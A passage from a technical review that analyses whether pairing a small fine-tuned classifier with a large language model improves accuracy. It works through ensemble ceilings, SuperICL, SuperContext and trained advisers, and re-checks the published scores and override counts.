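| MedMCQA | 15.6 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 30.6 | 69.4 | 0.16 |
| LogiQA | 13.7 | 38.1 | 19.8 | 28.4 | 71.6 | 0.02 |
| CSQA | 21.6 | 34.0 | 39.4 | 5.0 | 95.0 | −0.24 |

On ReClor, the small model (a RoBERTa) was right on 25.4% + 30.0% = 55.4% of questions and LLaMA on 32.6% + 30.0% = 62.6%. They had the same outcome on 30.0% + 12.0% = 42.0%. Unrelated models with those accuracies would have the same outcome on 0.554 × 0.626 + 0.446 × 0.374, or 51.4%, which gives

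$$k = \frac{0.420 - 0.514}{1 - 0.514} \approx -0.19$$

Always choosing the correct answer when either model has it would add 25.4 points to LLaMA's score. That looks like a big opportunity, although Wang and colleagues' own method of combining the two models added only 3.4. The models tend to fail on the same questions in MedMCQA, which is the more usual pattern, but their errors on LogiQA are close to unrelated.

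### Lucky guesses

The ceiling counts every right answer, including lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random would be right on about a quarter of those the large model gets wrong. LLaMA got 42.1% of the LogiQA questions wrong, so random guessing would have given the right answer to those questions in about 10.5% of all cases, compared with 13.7% for RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Points a guesser would add to the ceiling | Points the small model adds | Small model's accuracy where the large one is right (%) | Small model's accuracy where the large one is wrong (%) |
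|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 9.4 | 25.4 | 48 | 68 |
| MedMCQA | 11.6 | 15.6 | 50 | 34 |
| LogiQA | 10.5 | 13.7 | 34 | 32 |
| CSQA (five options) | 5.3 | 21.6 | 54 | 81 |

If random guesses replaced RoBERTa's answers on LogiQA, the ceiling for a perfect choice between the two models' answers would fall only from 71.6% to 68.4%. Guessing accounts for 10.5 points of that 68.4%, and no real method could gain them, because lucky guesses can't be told from unlucky ones without checking the answers. In the extreme case, four programs that always answer A, B, C and D respectively have a combined ceiling of 100%, although none of them uses the question.

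After this correction, LogiQA and MedMCQA have about 3 and 4 points left. ReClor and CSQA have about 16 each, but those points look odd given the last two columns. RoBERTa did considerably better on the ReClor questions that LLaMA got wrong than on the ones LLaMA got right. The difference is too large to be explained by the small sample. If the two models' answers were independent, both would be right on about 173 of the 500 questions, give or take 5, but the actual number was 150.

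### Do ReClor's shortcuts explain the pattern?

ReClor has a known weakness that could be responsible, which is that the answer options themselves contain clues to which one is correct. Yu, Jiang and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, report in *ReClor* (2020) that they also trained models on the options alone. RoBERTa-base, the smaller of two versions they tested, got 48.8% of the validation questions right this way, compared with 55.0% when it also had the passage and the question. Some of the clues are very simple. Correct options are slightly longer on average, and 65% of the occurrences of "motive" in the training options were in correct ones, although only a quarter of all options are correct. The RoBERTa that Wang and colleagues used scored almost the same as RoBERTa-base with the full question, so much of its accuracy probably comes from the wording of the options.

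Clues like these work regardless of how difficult the reasoning is, which explains how a small model can be right where LLaMA is wrong. But if they worked equally well on all questions, $k$ would be about 0. For $k$ to be clearly negative, the clues would have to work best on the questions LLaMA is most likely to get wrong.

Published scores allow a rough check of this. Yu and colleagues divided their 1,000 test questions into 440 EASY ones, which at least one of five models answered correctly from the options alone in all four of its training runs, and 560 HARD ones. RoBERTa-base got 71.1% of the EASY questions right and 30.7% of the HARD ones. The gap is much smaller for large models. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Jian and Yang, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 61.8% on EASY and 55.4% on HARD, and GPT-4o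 scored 90.5% and 88.4%.

If RoBERTa-base's errors and GPT-3.5's are unrelated within each group, these scores imply a $k$ of about +0.03 over the whole test set. LLaMA would have to score about 47 points lower on EASY questions than on HARD ones for the division between them to produce a $k$ of −0.19. The graduate students Yu and colleagues tested on a sample of 100 questions scored only 10 points lower on the EASY ones. This check uses a different part of ReClor and different large models, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. Shortcuts probably account for a good part of RoBERTa's score, and so for some of the 25.4 points, but not for the negative $k$.

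LLaMA 3's low score of 62.6% is another possible explanation. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) reports that LLaMA 3's predecessor, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, got 80.3% of 943 other ReClor questions right with five worked examples in the prompt. A better prompt might therefore have removed many of the errors that RoBERTa seems able to correct, without a second model. Still, if the prompt caused errors more or less at random, it would push $k$ towards 0 but not past it.

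That leaves the negative values unexplained, and CSQA's is larger than ReClor's. In one passage, Wang and colleagues also attribute the ReClor counts to a different large model, DeepSeek r1-14B, but the counts match LLaMA's 313 correct answers, while DeepSeek's total would be 357. 88% is not a safe estimate of what this pair could achieve until someone publishes both models' answers to each question.

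### When the large model has the labels too

Goel and colleagues report a much lower ceiling, averaged over many more comparisons. They paired four small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three larger ones of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. After fine-tuning on each task, the small models were right on 79.2% of test cases on average. The larger ones scored 75.1% before training on the tasks and 86.3% after fine-tuning on correct labels.

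The perfect-choice ceiling for the two fine-tuned models was 89.2%, so the small model could add at most 2.9 points to the larger one. The small model was right on nearly four-fifths of all cases, but on only about a fifth of those the larger model got wrong. Fine-tuning the larger model had already added 11.2 points. If the shop can fine-tune its large model, that will probably help more than any method of combining it with the classifier.

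These larger models are small by current standards, and the two models could differ more on some tasks than the averages suggest. But the result fits the earlier finding by Kumar and colleagues that a large model closes most of the gap with a small one when it trains on the same labels.

### Repairs and destroyed answers

A ceiling of 93% helps the shop only if it can tell which model is right. Programmers can check by running tests. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled the output of ten code models and found that the number of problems solved by at least one of them was up to 83% higher than the number solved by the best single model. Selecting the programs that most resembled the others worked badly, since models often made the same mistake. A varied set of candidates achieved up to 95% of the ceiling,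 because automatic tests could then identify a program that worked. The shop has no such test and has to send each message to one team.

With an imperfect choice, some replacements correct an error and others ruin an answer that was already right. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Before Diversity*, derive an exact formula for the net effect. A system starts with one model's answers and opens some of them to replacement. Each opened case then falls into one of four groups:

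| Original answer | Replacement | Effect on the number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 (repaired) |
| Right | Wrong | −1 (destroyed) |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

Cases that stay closed keep their answers and contribute nothing. If $o$ is the share of all cases that the system opens, $r$ the share of those opened cases that it repairs, and $d$ the share that it destroys, then

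$$\text{gain in accuracy} = o\,(r - d)$$

Suppose the shop's classifier is right on 850 of 1,000 messages, and the shop lets the large model replace the answer on the 200 messages where the classifier is least confident. The large model repairs 60 answers and destroys 25. Then $o$ is 0.2, $r$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.125, so accuracy rises by 3.5 points to 88.5%. If the shop let the large model replace the answer on all 1,000 messages, it would repair 80 answers and destroy 130, and accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%.

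The formula is only a count, so it holds for any pair of models, regardless of their calibration or similarity, and for any rule for opening cases. It also shows that overall agreement between the models is not very informative, because the gain depends on the balance between repairs and correct answers destroyed among the opened cases.

Li and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 180 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One model answered each question three times. If all three answers agreed, the system kept the first one. Otherwise, four models from other families also answered, and another model call produced a final answer from all the proposals. The system opened 48 questions and corrected 11 more answers than it destroyed. Since $r - d$ was 11/48 and $o$ was 48/180, accuracy rose by 11/180, or 6.1 points, from 68.9% to 75.0%.

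Replacing the answer on every question would have gained only 6 correct answers instead of 11, because on the 132 questions that the rule protected, it would have made 13 correct answers wrong and corrected only 8 wrong ones. These experiments used only general-purpose language models, not small models fine-tuned on labels, so the results illustrate the formula but provide no evidence about how many errors a small supervised model would correct.

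To open the right cases, a system needs some sign of which answers are doubtful. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two conditions for a team of people and language models to do better than its members. The members' errors must differ, and their confidence must be higher when they are right. The four-way table measures only the first condition.

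### When a weaker partner helps

A less accurate model can also improve a more accurate one through the use of confidence. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) has the clearest analysis of when this happens, based on people working with image classifiers. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images.

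In their mathematical model, each classifier gives every label a score, which is partly signal and partly noise. Let $s_1$ be the strength of the stronger partner's signal relative to the noise, $s_2$ the strength of the weaker one's, and $\rho$ the correlation between their scores once the true label is fixed. Rearranging their formula for the best possible combination gives

$$s_{\text{pair}}^2 = s_1^2 + \frac{(s_2 - \rho s_1)^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

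The last term is what the weaker partner contributes. It falls to zero when $s_2 / s_1$ equals $\rho$, so the weaker partner helps as long as its signal, as a fraction of the stronger one's, is larger than the correlation between them. (Below that point the formula gives a gain again, because an ideal combiner could subtract the weaker partner's score to cancel shared noise. Averaging or voting can't do this.)

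For example, on a two-label task where the models have signal strengths of 2 and 1.5, the stronger model alone is right 92.1% of the time and the weaker one 85.6%.

| Correlation between the models' scores | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% |
| 0.4 | 93.5% |
| 0.7 | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 92.1% |

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. If the small model and the large language model were as correlated as two of those networks, an accuracy gap like the one in the example would leave almost nothing to gain. They may well be less correlated, since only the small model was trained on the shop's labels, but they take the same text as input and their pretraining overlaps.

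The experiments used a stricter test than whether a pair beat its more accurate member. A person paired with a network had to do better than both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Pairs passed this test only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy, and pairs that included AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always pass. A similar test for the shop would compare adding the classifier with adding a second large model.

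Much of the benefit depended on confidence. On the most distorted images, combining only the labels chosen by a person and a network gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding both partners' confidence raised this to 72.2%. On the least distorted images, it raised accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7%. The network's confidence mattered more than the person's, perhaps because the network scored every label while the person gave only a single rating.

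All of this assumes that whoever combines the answers knows how strongly they are correlated. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a person doesn't. In its model, the effect of advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows and on how the person misuses it. One common misuse is correlation neglect, treating the advice as independent when it rests partly on the same evidence as the person's own view. Suppose both of the shop's models label the message about the impeller "delivery" because of the words "isn't moving". The second prediction adds no new evidence, but anyone who counts it as independent will become more confident in the wrong label.

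## What happens when the small model's prediction is put in the large model's prompt?

A developer can put the small model's label and confidence in the large model's prompt and let the large model weigh the two models' answers. The developer then doesn't need access to the large model's weights or probabilities, or an estimate of how correlated the two models are.

In SuperICL, the version that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2023, the procedure has six steps:

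1. Fine-tune the small model on the whole labelled training set.
2. Pick a few training examples at random.
3. Run the small model on each of them and record its label and confidence.
4. Write the examples into the prompt, each with the small model's label, its confidence and the correct label.
5. Run the small model on the new case, and add the case to the end of the prompt with the small model's label and confidence.
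6. Let the large model complete the prompt with a final label. If that label differs from the small model's, a further prompt can ask for an explanation.

For the shop, the prompt might look like this:

> Sort the last message into delivery, repairs or refunds. A classifier trained on this shop's past messages has suggested a label for each one, which you may use as a guide.
>
> Message: "My kettle came this morning and it's cracked." Classifier: delivery (0.93). Correct label: delivery.
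>
> Message: "The toaster you mended has died again, I'd like my money back." Classifier: repairs (0.54). Correct label: refunds.
>
> Message: "The impeller just hums and the water isn't moving." Classifier: delivery (0.48). Correct label:

The examples give the large model a short record of how the classifier has done, including whether it was right when its confidence was 0.54. The record probably overstates the classifier's accuracy a little, because the examples come from its training set, and classifiers are usually more accurate on cases they have trained on.

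### Gain over the large model and gain over the small one

The shop's large model labels 80% of messages correctly, and its classifier labels 85% correctly. If the large model copies the classifier's label every time, its accuracy rises to 85%, but the shop could get the same accuracy from the classifier alone, without paying for the large model.

So there are two gains to measure. If $L$ is the large model's score, $S$ the small model's and $C$ the score of the combination, then

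$$C - L = (S - L) + (C - S)$$

Copying the small model's prediction is enough to produce the first term on the right. The second term is the combination's improvement over the small model. When the small model is the better of the two, that improvement is the only reason to use the large one. When the large model is better, $C - L$ is the comparison that matters. Papers on this method tend to report $C - L$ as their main result.

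### SuperICL on standard tests

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a collection of English classification tasks. They report average scores of 81.32 for GPT-3.5 with 32 examples in its prompt, 88.68 for RoBERTa alone and 89.90 for SuperICL, which combines the two models. Copying RoBERTa's predictions would have produced 7.36 points of SuperICL's 8.58-point gain over GPT-3.5, so combining the models added 1.22 points.

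However, those averages don't match the individual scores. SuperICL's eight published scores average 87.5, not 89.9. The individual tasks are a safer guide, and Xu and colleagues examined three of them in detail by removing parts of the prompt. The three were MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; SST-2, the film-review task; and MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing.

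| What the large model saw | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, nothing from RoBERTa | 80.80 | 91.39 | 60.05 |
| Examples with RoBERTa's labels and confidence, but no prediction for the new case | 81.23 | 92.43 | 65.69 |
| RoBERTa's label for the new case only | 88.84 | 96.44 | 83.58 |
| Label and confidence for the new case, no examples | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
| Label for the new case and examples, no confidence | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
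| Everything | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
| *RoBERTa alone* | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |

Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary prompting comes from RoBERTa's label for the new case. Removing the label loses most of the improvement, while including only the label brings accuracy within half a point of the full method on MNLI and SST-2. On MRPC, adding either the examples or the confidence to the label doesn't improve accuracy, but adding both improves it by about 2.5 points. GPT-3.5 may have needed the examples to interpret RoBERTa's confidence.

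The gains over RoBERTa are small in absolute terms. On SST-2, SuperICL got three more sentences right out of 872. On four of GLUE's other test sets, the gain was between 0.02 and 0.14 points. The exception is MRPC, where SuperICL got 12 more pairs right out of 408.

These results depend partly on which examples are in the prompt, so Xu and colleagues repeated the three tests with five random draws. The published scores for MNLI and SST-2 are the best of the five. On SST-2, the other four draws each classified only one more sentence correctly than RoBERTa. The MRPC gain is more reliable, since SuperICL beat RoBERTa in every draw, with scores from 84.31 to 87.99. Its scores also varied much less than those of ordinary prompting, which ranged from 60.05 to 73.53 on the same task.

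But Xu and colleagues used a weak RoBERTa on MRPC. In *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles*, Mojarradi, McCraith and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large from Hugging Face that scored 89.71 on MRPC without help from a large model. That is higher than SuperICL's 86.03 and any of the five draws. The two papers report identical RoBERTa scores on MNLI and SST-2. On MRPC, GPT-3.5 was probably correcting errors that better fine-tuning would have removed for less money.

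A test with a stronger small model supports this. When Xu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa-v3-large, the small model's own MRPC score rose from 83.09 to 90.44, and GPT-3.5 added only 0.49 points, or two sentence pairs. The gains on MNLI and SST-2 were 0.27 and 0.23 points. They attributed the smaller gains to the two models being closer in capability, and expected larger gains from a more advanced large model.

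### Labels in English, tests in 15 languages

XNLI fits the original argument better. It has the same task as MNLI in 15 languages, but the small model gets labelled examples only in English. GPT-3.5 might therefore contribute a better grasp of German or Spanish from its pretraining, which the English labels don't provide.

The small model here was XLM-V, which its developers designed for many languages. It averaged 73.03, GPT-3.5 averaged 64.94 and the combination averaged 74.11, so the gain over the small model was 1.08 points. Three languages account for most of the improvement:

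| Language | GPT-3.5 | XLM-V | Combined | Gain over XLM-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.78 | 75.23 | 80.28 | +5.05 |
| Spanish | 76.79 | 77.07 | 81.38 | +4.31 |
| Russian | 65.39 | 73.53 | 76.85 | +3.32 |
| French | 74.99 | 77.01 | 77.47 | +0.46 |
| Swahili | 56.13 | 67.43 | 68.94 | +1.51 |
| Urdu | 51.18 | 63.57 | 57.90 | −5.67 |

The German and Spanish results are what would be expected if the two models complemented each other. Both models are fairly good and close in accuracy, and together they beat either one alone by more than four points. The models are also fairly good and close in accuracy in French, but combining them gained almost nothing, which is hard to explain.

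In Urdu, the combination was nearly six points worse than XLM-V alone. GPT-3.5 was weakest in Urdu, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it lacked ability in the language. That can't be the full explanation, because it scored only about five points higher in Swahili, where adding it did no harm. A shop with Urdu-speaking customers would have lost accuracy by adding the large model, and would have found out only by testing Urdu separately, because the average across languages still went up.

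### SuperContext on unfamiliar data

SuperContext, by Yang and colleagues, has fewer steps than SuperICL. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-large (334 million parameters) on each GLUE task and tested it on out-of-distribution cases, which came from other sources. The large model's prompt contained an instruction, the case, and ELECTRA's label and confidence. They also had the large model rate from 0 to 1 how much ELECTRA's prediction had influenced it and name the words that mattered most. The main ChatGPT version included no worked examples, which made the prompt about 30 times shorter than one with 16 examples. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 did best with 16 examples that also showed ELECTRA's predictions.

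The tests covered eight tasks and 15 datasets, with up to 3,000 cases from each. ELECTRA has two scores below because the ChatGPT and Llama 2 tests used different samples of cases.

| System | Tests with ChatGPT | Tests with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 66.67 | 55.92 |
| Large model with 16 examples | 72.28 | 58.54 |
| SuperContext without confidence | 78.43 | 75.68 |
| SuperContext, no examples | 80.05 | 73.89 |
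| SuperContext, 16 examples | not tested | 79.08 |
| *ELECTRA alone* | 79.86 | 76.84 |

SuperContext raised ChatGPT's score by 13.38 points, but ELECTRA alone already scored 13.19 points higher than ChatGPT, so the combination beat ELECTRA by 0.19 points. The combination scored slightly higher than ELECTRA on six of the eight tasks, slightly lower on MNLI, and two points lower on STS-B, which tests how well a model rates the similarity of two sentences.

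A difference this small is unsurprising, since ChatGPT changed only about 3% of ELECTRA's labels. It may have changed hardly any when the prompt left out ELECTRA's confidence, because its scores on seven of the eight tasks were then identical to ELECTRA's to two decimal places. Yang and colleagues credit the confidence with a significant improvement in the average, but most of that improvement comes from MNLI, where leaving the confidence out for some reason lowered the score by ten points. Asking ChatGPT to explain which examples and reasons had influenced it also lowered the average, to 78.77.

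Llama 2 appears to do better, with a gain of 2.24 points over ELECTRA. The average weights each dataset equally, so the contribution of a task is its change in score multiplied by its number of datasets:

| Training task | Test datasets | ELECTRA | ELECTRA with Llama 2 | Change | Change × datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4 | 95.42 | 95.45 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| MNLI | 2 | 87.29 | 87.14 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
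| QNLI | 1 | 82.69 | 82.17 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| RTE | 2 | 78.84 | 79.07 | +0.23 | +0.46 |
| MRPC | 2 | 37.59 | 54.63 | +17.04 | +34.08 |
| QQP | 2 | 77.18 | 77.18 | 0 | 0 |
| STS-B | 1 | 80.74 | 80.74 | 0 | 0 |
| CoLA | 1 | 45.73 | 45.47 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Total | 15 | | | | +33.58 |

The 2.24-point gain is 33.58 divided by 15. MRPC alone contributes 34.08 / 15, or 2.27 points, slightly more than the whole gain. On the other 13 datasets, the combination scored an average of 0.04 points lower than ELECTRA.

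The MRPC result is strange. Most of the gain comes from one dataset of paired Quora questions, on which accuracy rose from 27.66% to 57.22%. The task has two labels, so ELECTRA's starting accuracy was far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The same model got 54.36% of a larger sample of Quora pairs right in the ChatGPT tests. Yang and colleagues also report that Llama 2 changed only about 2% of ELECTRA's labels on MRPC, which could raise accuracy by at most about 2 points, not 17. That count may refer to a different version of the prompt, or one of the numbers may be wrong. In either case, I would put little weight on the 2.24 points.

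The method can also lower accuracy, as it did on the Quora pairs. ELECTRA had been trained to recognize paraphrases in news sentences, and it did little better than guessing on questions from the public. ChatGPT by itself got 69.94% of them right, more than 15 points ahead of ELECTRA. With ELECTRA's label and confidence in its prompt, ChatGPT got only 55.06% right, even though broad pretraining is supposed to make up for a narrow classifier's weakness in this situation.

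### Questions that have no answer

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on SQuAD 2.0, where the large model has to write an answer to a question about a short passage. About half of the 11,873 test questions can't be answered from the passage. The large model should copy the shortest phrase that answers the question, or return a question mark if there isn't one. The small model was a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, and its answer appeared in the prompt as a "potential answer".

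| System | Unanswerable questions right (%) | Answerable questions right (%) | All questions right (%) | Output in the required format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32.35 | 79.35 | 55.82 | 96.97 |
| ChatGPT with 16 examples | 13.22 | 76.25 | 44.69 | 99.49 |
| ChatGPT with SuperContext | 54.65 | 60.71 | 57.68 | 85.18 |

Yang and colleagues present the rise from 32.35% to 54.65% as a reduction in hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false or unsupported things. ChatGPT did invent fewer answers, correctly declining to answer roughly 1,325 more of the unanswerable questions, but it also got roughly 1,105 fewer of the answerable ones right. The net gain was about 220 questions, or 1.86 points.

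A system can always score better on unanswerable questions by answering less often. If it returned a question mark every time, it would get all of them right and score about 50% on the whole test. We can therefore compare SuperContext with refusing at random. ChatGPT alone answered 67.65% of the unanswerable questions. Replacing a random third of all its answers with question marks would raise its accuracy on the unanswerable questions to about 54.65% and lower its accuracy on answerable ones from 79.35% to about 53%. SuperContext's accuracy on answerable questions was 60.71%, so RoBERTa's suggestions did help ChatGPT refuse the right questions, though most of the improvement could have come from refusing more often.

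Whether it is worth losing some correct answers to avoid invented ones depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The shop might give up a few correct replies about its returns policy to avoid stating a false deadline, but a student revising for an exam might not accept the same trade.

Formatting problems complicate this further. Malformed output rose from 3% to 15% of ChatGPT's replies, and the scoring seems to have treated at least some malformed replies as refusals. An inconsistency in Llama 2's results suggests this. Its reported accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 3.72% to 63.65% with SuperContext, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed. Half the questions are unanswerable, so the overall score should have risen by about 30 points, but it rose only from 46.48% to 47.91%. About 60% of Llama 2's replies were malformed both with and without SuperContext. If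 the scoring counted these as refusals everywhere except in the 3.72% figure, the numbers roughly add up, and the apparent 60-point improvement disappears.

Yang and colleagues give no score for RoBERTa alone on this task, but it very likely does better than ChatGPT with SuperContext. In the original RoBERTa paper, Liu, Ott and colleagues reported that RoBERTa-large gave exactly the right answer to 86.5% of the same test questions, almost 29 percentage points more than ChatGPT with SuperContext.

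### Repeating the experiment with later models

In 2023, ChatGPT scored 41.54% on the MNLI-style tests when given no examples, while guessing would score about 33%. A current model would do much better, so the gains these papers report over the large model are mostly of historical interest. Later experiments are more useful for judging whether the two models together beat the better one alone.

Mojarradi and colleagues repeated SuperICL with Llama 3 8B and several small models. On MNLI, all five small models did better alone than with Llama 3. RoBERTa alone scored 88.68. Llama 3 scored 86.71 when it was given RoBERTa's prediction without worked examples, and 78.59 when the prompt also contained 32 examples. On MRPC, combining Llama 3 with a single small model at best matched that model's score, except for one combination that got one more pair right. Worked examples had helped GPT-3.5 but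 mostly lowered Llama 3's scores on these two tasks.

Putting the small model's prediction in the prompt helped more when the small model was weak. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, MobileBERT scored 52.78 and Llama 3 scored at best 55.43, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Together they scored 60.33. Adding Llama 3 to ELECTRA, which scored 67.43 alone, raised the score by only 0.27. This fits the finding of Steyvers and colleagues that partners need to be fairly close in accuracy.

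In the same experiments, worked examples made a small model's predictions useful even though most of them were wrong. Mojarradi and colleagues tested the models on sorting 700 medical exam questions into dentistry and surgery, using small models fine-tuned on MNLI rather than on medical questions. ELECTRA got only 29.86% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding ELECTRA's prediction to the prompt without any examples lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 70.29% to 57.00%. With eight examples that showed ELECTRA's predictions beside the correct labels, Llama 3 scored 78.57%, compared with 75.29% for eight ordinary examples. Llama 3 apparently learned from the eight examples not to rely on ELECTRA's predictions, and perhaps to reverse them.

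Mojarradi and colleagues propose putting several small models' predictions in the prompt. The best versions beat the best single small model on all four standard tasks in the study, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. But the researchers picked those versions from over 500 experiments on the same test cases, so some of the advantage is luck. On MNLI, a majority vote of the small models alone did slightly better.

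*ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (Beno, 2025) reports the clearest success. Beno fine-tuned ELECTRA on about 102,000 film and business reviews labelled negative, neutral or positive, then included ELECTRA's label in the prompt for GPT-4o-mini. The smaller version of ELECTRA has 110 million parameters. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over two runs.

| Test reviews | Share of ELECTRA's training data | ELECTRA Base | GPT-4o-mini | Together |
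|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent, round 1 | 79% | 82.12 | 81.16 | 86.40 |
| DynaSent, round 2 | 13% | 70.67 | 77.02 | 75.33 |
| Stanford film reviews | 8% | 69.04 | 69.99 | 70.88 |
| All | 100% | 79.14 | 79.41 | 82.50 |

Overall, the pair scored 3.09 points higher than the better of the two models, which were about equally good alone. Most of the gain came from the kind of review that dominated ELECTRA's training. On the second round of DynaSent, where GPT-4o-mini was six points better than ELECTRA, adding ELECTRA's label lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 1.69 points. ChatGPT's score on the Quora pairs fell in the same way, but by much more.

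Two other results limit what we can conclude from the 3.09-point gain. ELECTRA Large, with 335 million parameters, scored 82.76 alone, so using a somewhat bigger classifier helped as much as adding GPT-4o-mini to the smaller one. Adding GPT-4o-mini to ELECTRA Large raised the score by another 1.04 points, to 83.80. Beno also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same reviews, and it scored 86.70 alone. Including ELECTRA's predictions in the fine-tuned model's prompt lowered its score.

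Unlike the 2023 papers, Beno found no benefit from including the small model's confidence in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.66 when given ELECTRA Large's chosen label and the probability of each label, and 83.80 when given the chosen label alone. Adding retrieved examples of similar reviews didn't help either.

Some recent papers still leave out the comparison with the small model. In *Improving Narrative Classification and Explanation via Fine Tuned Language Models*, Tyagi, Bouri and Gupta (2025) tuned BERT to produce a generous shortlist of propaganda narrative labels for news articles, then had GPT-4o remove the wrong ones. F1 rose from 0.251 for GPT-4o alone to 0.467, and from 0.227 to 0.600 on articles about climate change. Using a small model to make a shortlist is sensible, since it leaves the large model an easier choice. But the paper gives no score for BERT alone, so readers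 can't tell how much GPT-4o's filtering contributed.

Another variant prompts the large model only for hard cases. In *KCM* (Dai, Tang and Zhuang, 2025), a small network keeps every case on which its confidence is above 0.98. For cases that reach the large model, the prompt includes a note of the small network's low confidence, which is meant to reduce the weight the large model gives to labels the small one handles well. On Amazon reviews, ChatGPT answered only about a third of the cases, and average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.4% for ChatGPT alone. Dai and colleagues did not test the system without the note, so the note may have made no difference.

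### Advice instead of a label

A label is very short, and the small model's training doesn't account for how the large model will use it. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small model to write plain-language advice for each case. During training, the small model writes several pieces of advice, the large model answers with each one in its prompt, and advice that led to better answers becomes more likely. The advisers are open models from the Qwen family, including one with 7 billion parameters, so they are larger than most of the classifiers above.

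On a set of tax calculations, the large model answered first, the adviser commented on the answer, and the large model revised it. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone and 76.8% with the trained adviser. Asawa and colleagues also gave the same adviser to GPT-5.2, which had not been used in the training, and its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 tax profiles, so these percentages are rough, but the gains are much larger than the one or two points that SuperICL and SuperContext added, at best, to the small model's average score.

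That comparison is not quite fair, because Asawa and colleagues measured the gain over the large model. Their baselines were the large model alone, an untrained adviser and an automatic method for improving prompts, which don't show how well the adviser would have done if trained to calculate the tax itself.

The adviser had to be trained. With an untrained adviser, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax problems fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. The adviser also has to supply something the large model lacks. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, a trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The same adviser raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8.

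## When does the large model follow the small model, and is it right to?

A prompted pair can score higher than its small model only where the large model overrides the small one. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 overrode RoBERTa on 0.22% of MNLI cases (81.81% of these overrides were right), 0.23% of SST-2 sentences (100% right) and 12.5% of MRPC pairs (64.71% right). In Yang and colleagues' SuperContext experiments, ChatGPT changed 3.02% of ELECTRA's labels, and 57.88% of those changes corrected an error. Llama 2 changed only 0.50%, and 52.13% of its changes were corrections.

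There are two useful benchmarks for these percentages. If a large model picked cases to override at random on a two-label task, its overrides would be right as often as the small model is wrong. To raise accuracy, more than half of them have to be right. RoBERTa got about 17% of the MRPC pairs wrong, so GPT-3.5's 64.71% beats both benchmarks easily. (With three labels, as in MNLI, both models can be wrong in different ways, so overrides can help even if fewer than half are right.)

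### Do the overrides add up to the reported gains?

For SuperICL they don't. The percentages convert neatly into whole numbers of cases, which makes this easy to check:

| Task | Test cases | Overrides | Correct overrides | Gain these allow | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 22 | 18 | 14 to 18 cases | 62 cases |
| SST-2 | 872 | 2 | 2 | 2 cases | 3 cases |
| MRPC | 408 | 51 | 33 | 15 cases | 12 cases |

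Changing 0.22% of answers can't raise accuracy by more than 0.22 points, yet the reported gain on MNLI is 0.63 points. On MRPC, the reported gain is smaller than 33 corrections and 18 new errors should have produced. The scores from the other random draws of examples don't match the override counts either, so the counts may come from another run. The counts still show that GPT-3.5 overrode RoBERTa much more often on MRPC than on the other two tasks, but they can't explain the size of the gains.

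The ChatGPT results hold up better. Yang and colleagues list the changes for eight tasks in an appendix, and 764 of the 1,320 changes were corrections. The table leaves out CoLA and STS-B, which GLUE scores by correlation instead of accuracy.

| Task | Labels changed | Changes that were right | ELECTRA's error rate | Gain these allow (points) | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97 of 12,000 | 71% | 5.2% | +0.34 | +0.35 |
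| MNLI | 66 of 6,000 | 42% | 12.7% | −0.17 to +0.47 | −0.06 |
| QNLI | 433 of 2,866 | 51% | 17.3% | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| RTE | 191 of 4,862 | 54% | 21.6% | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| QQP | 115 of 6,000 | 69% | 21.9% | +0.72 | +0.57 |
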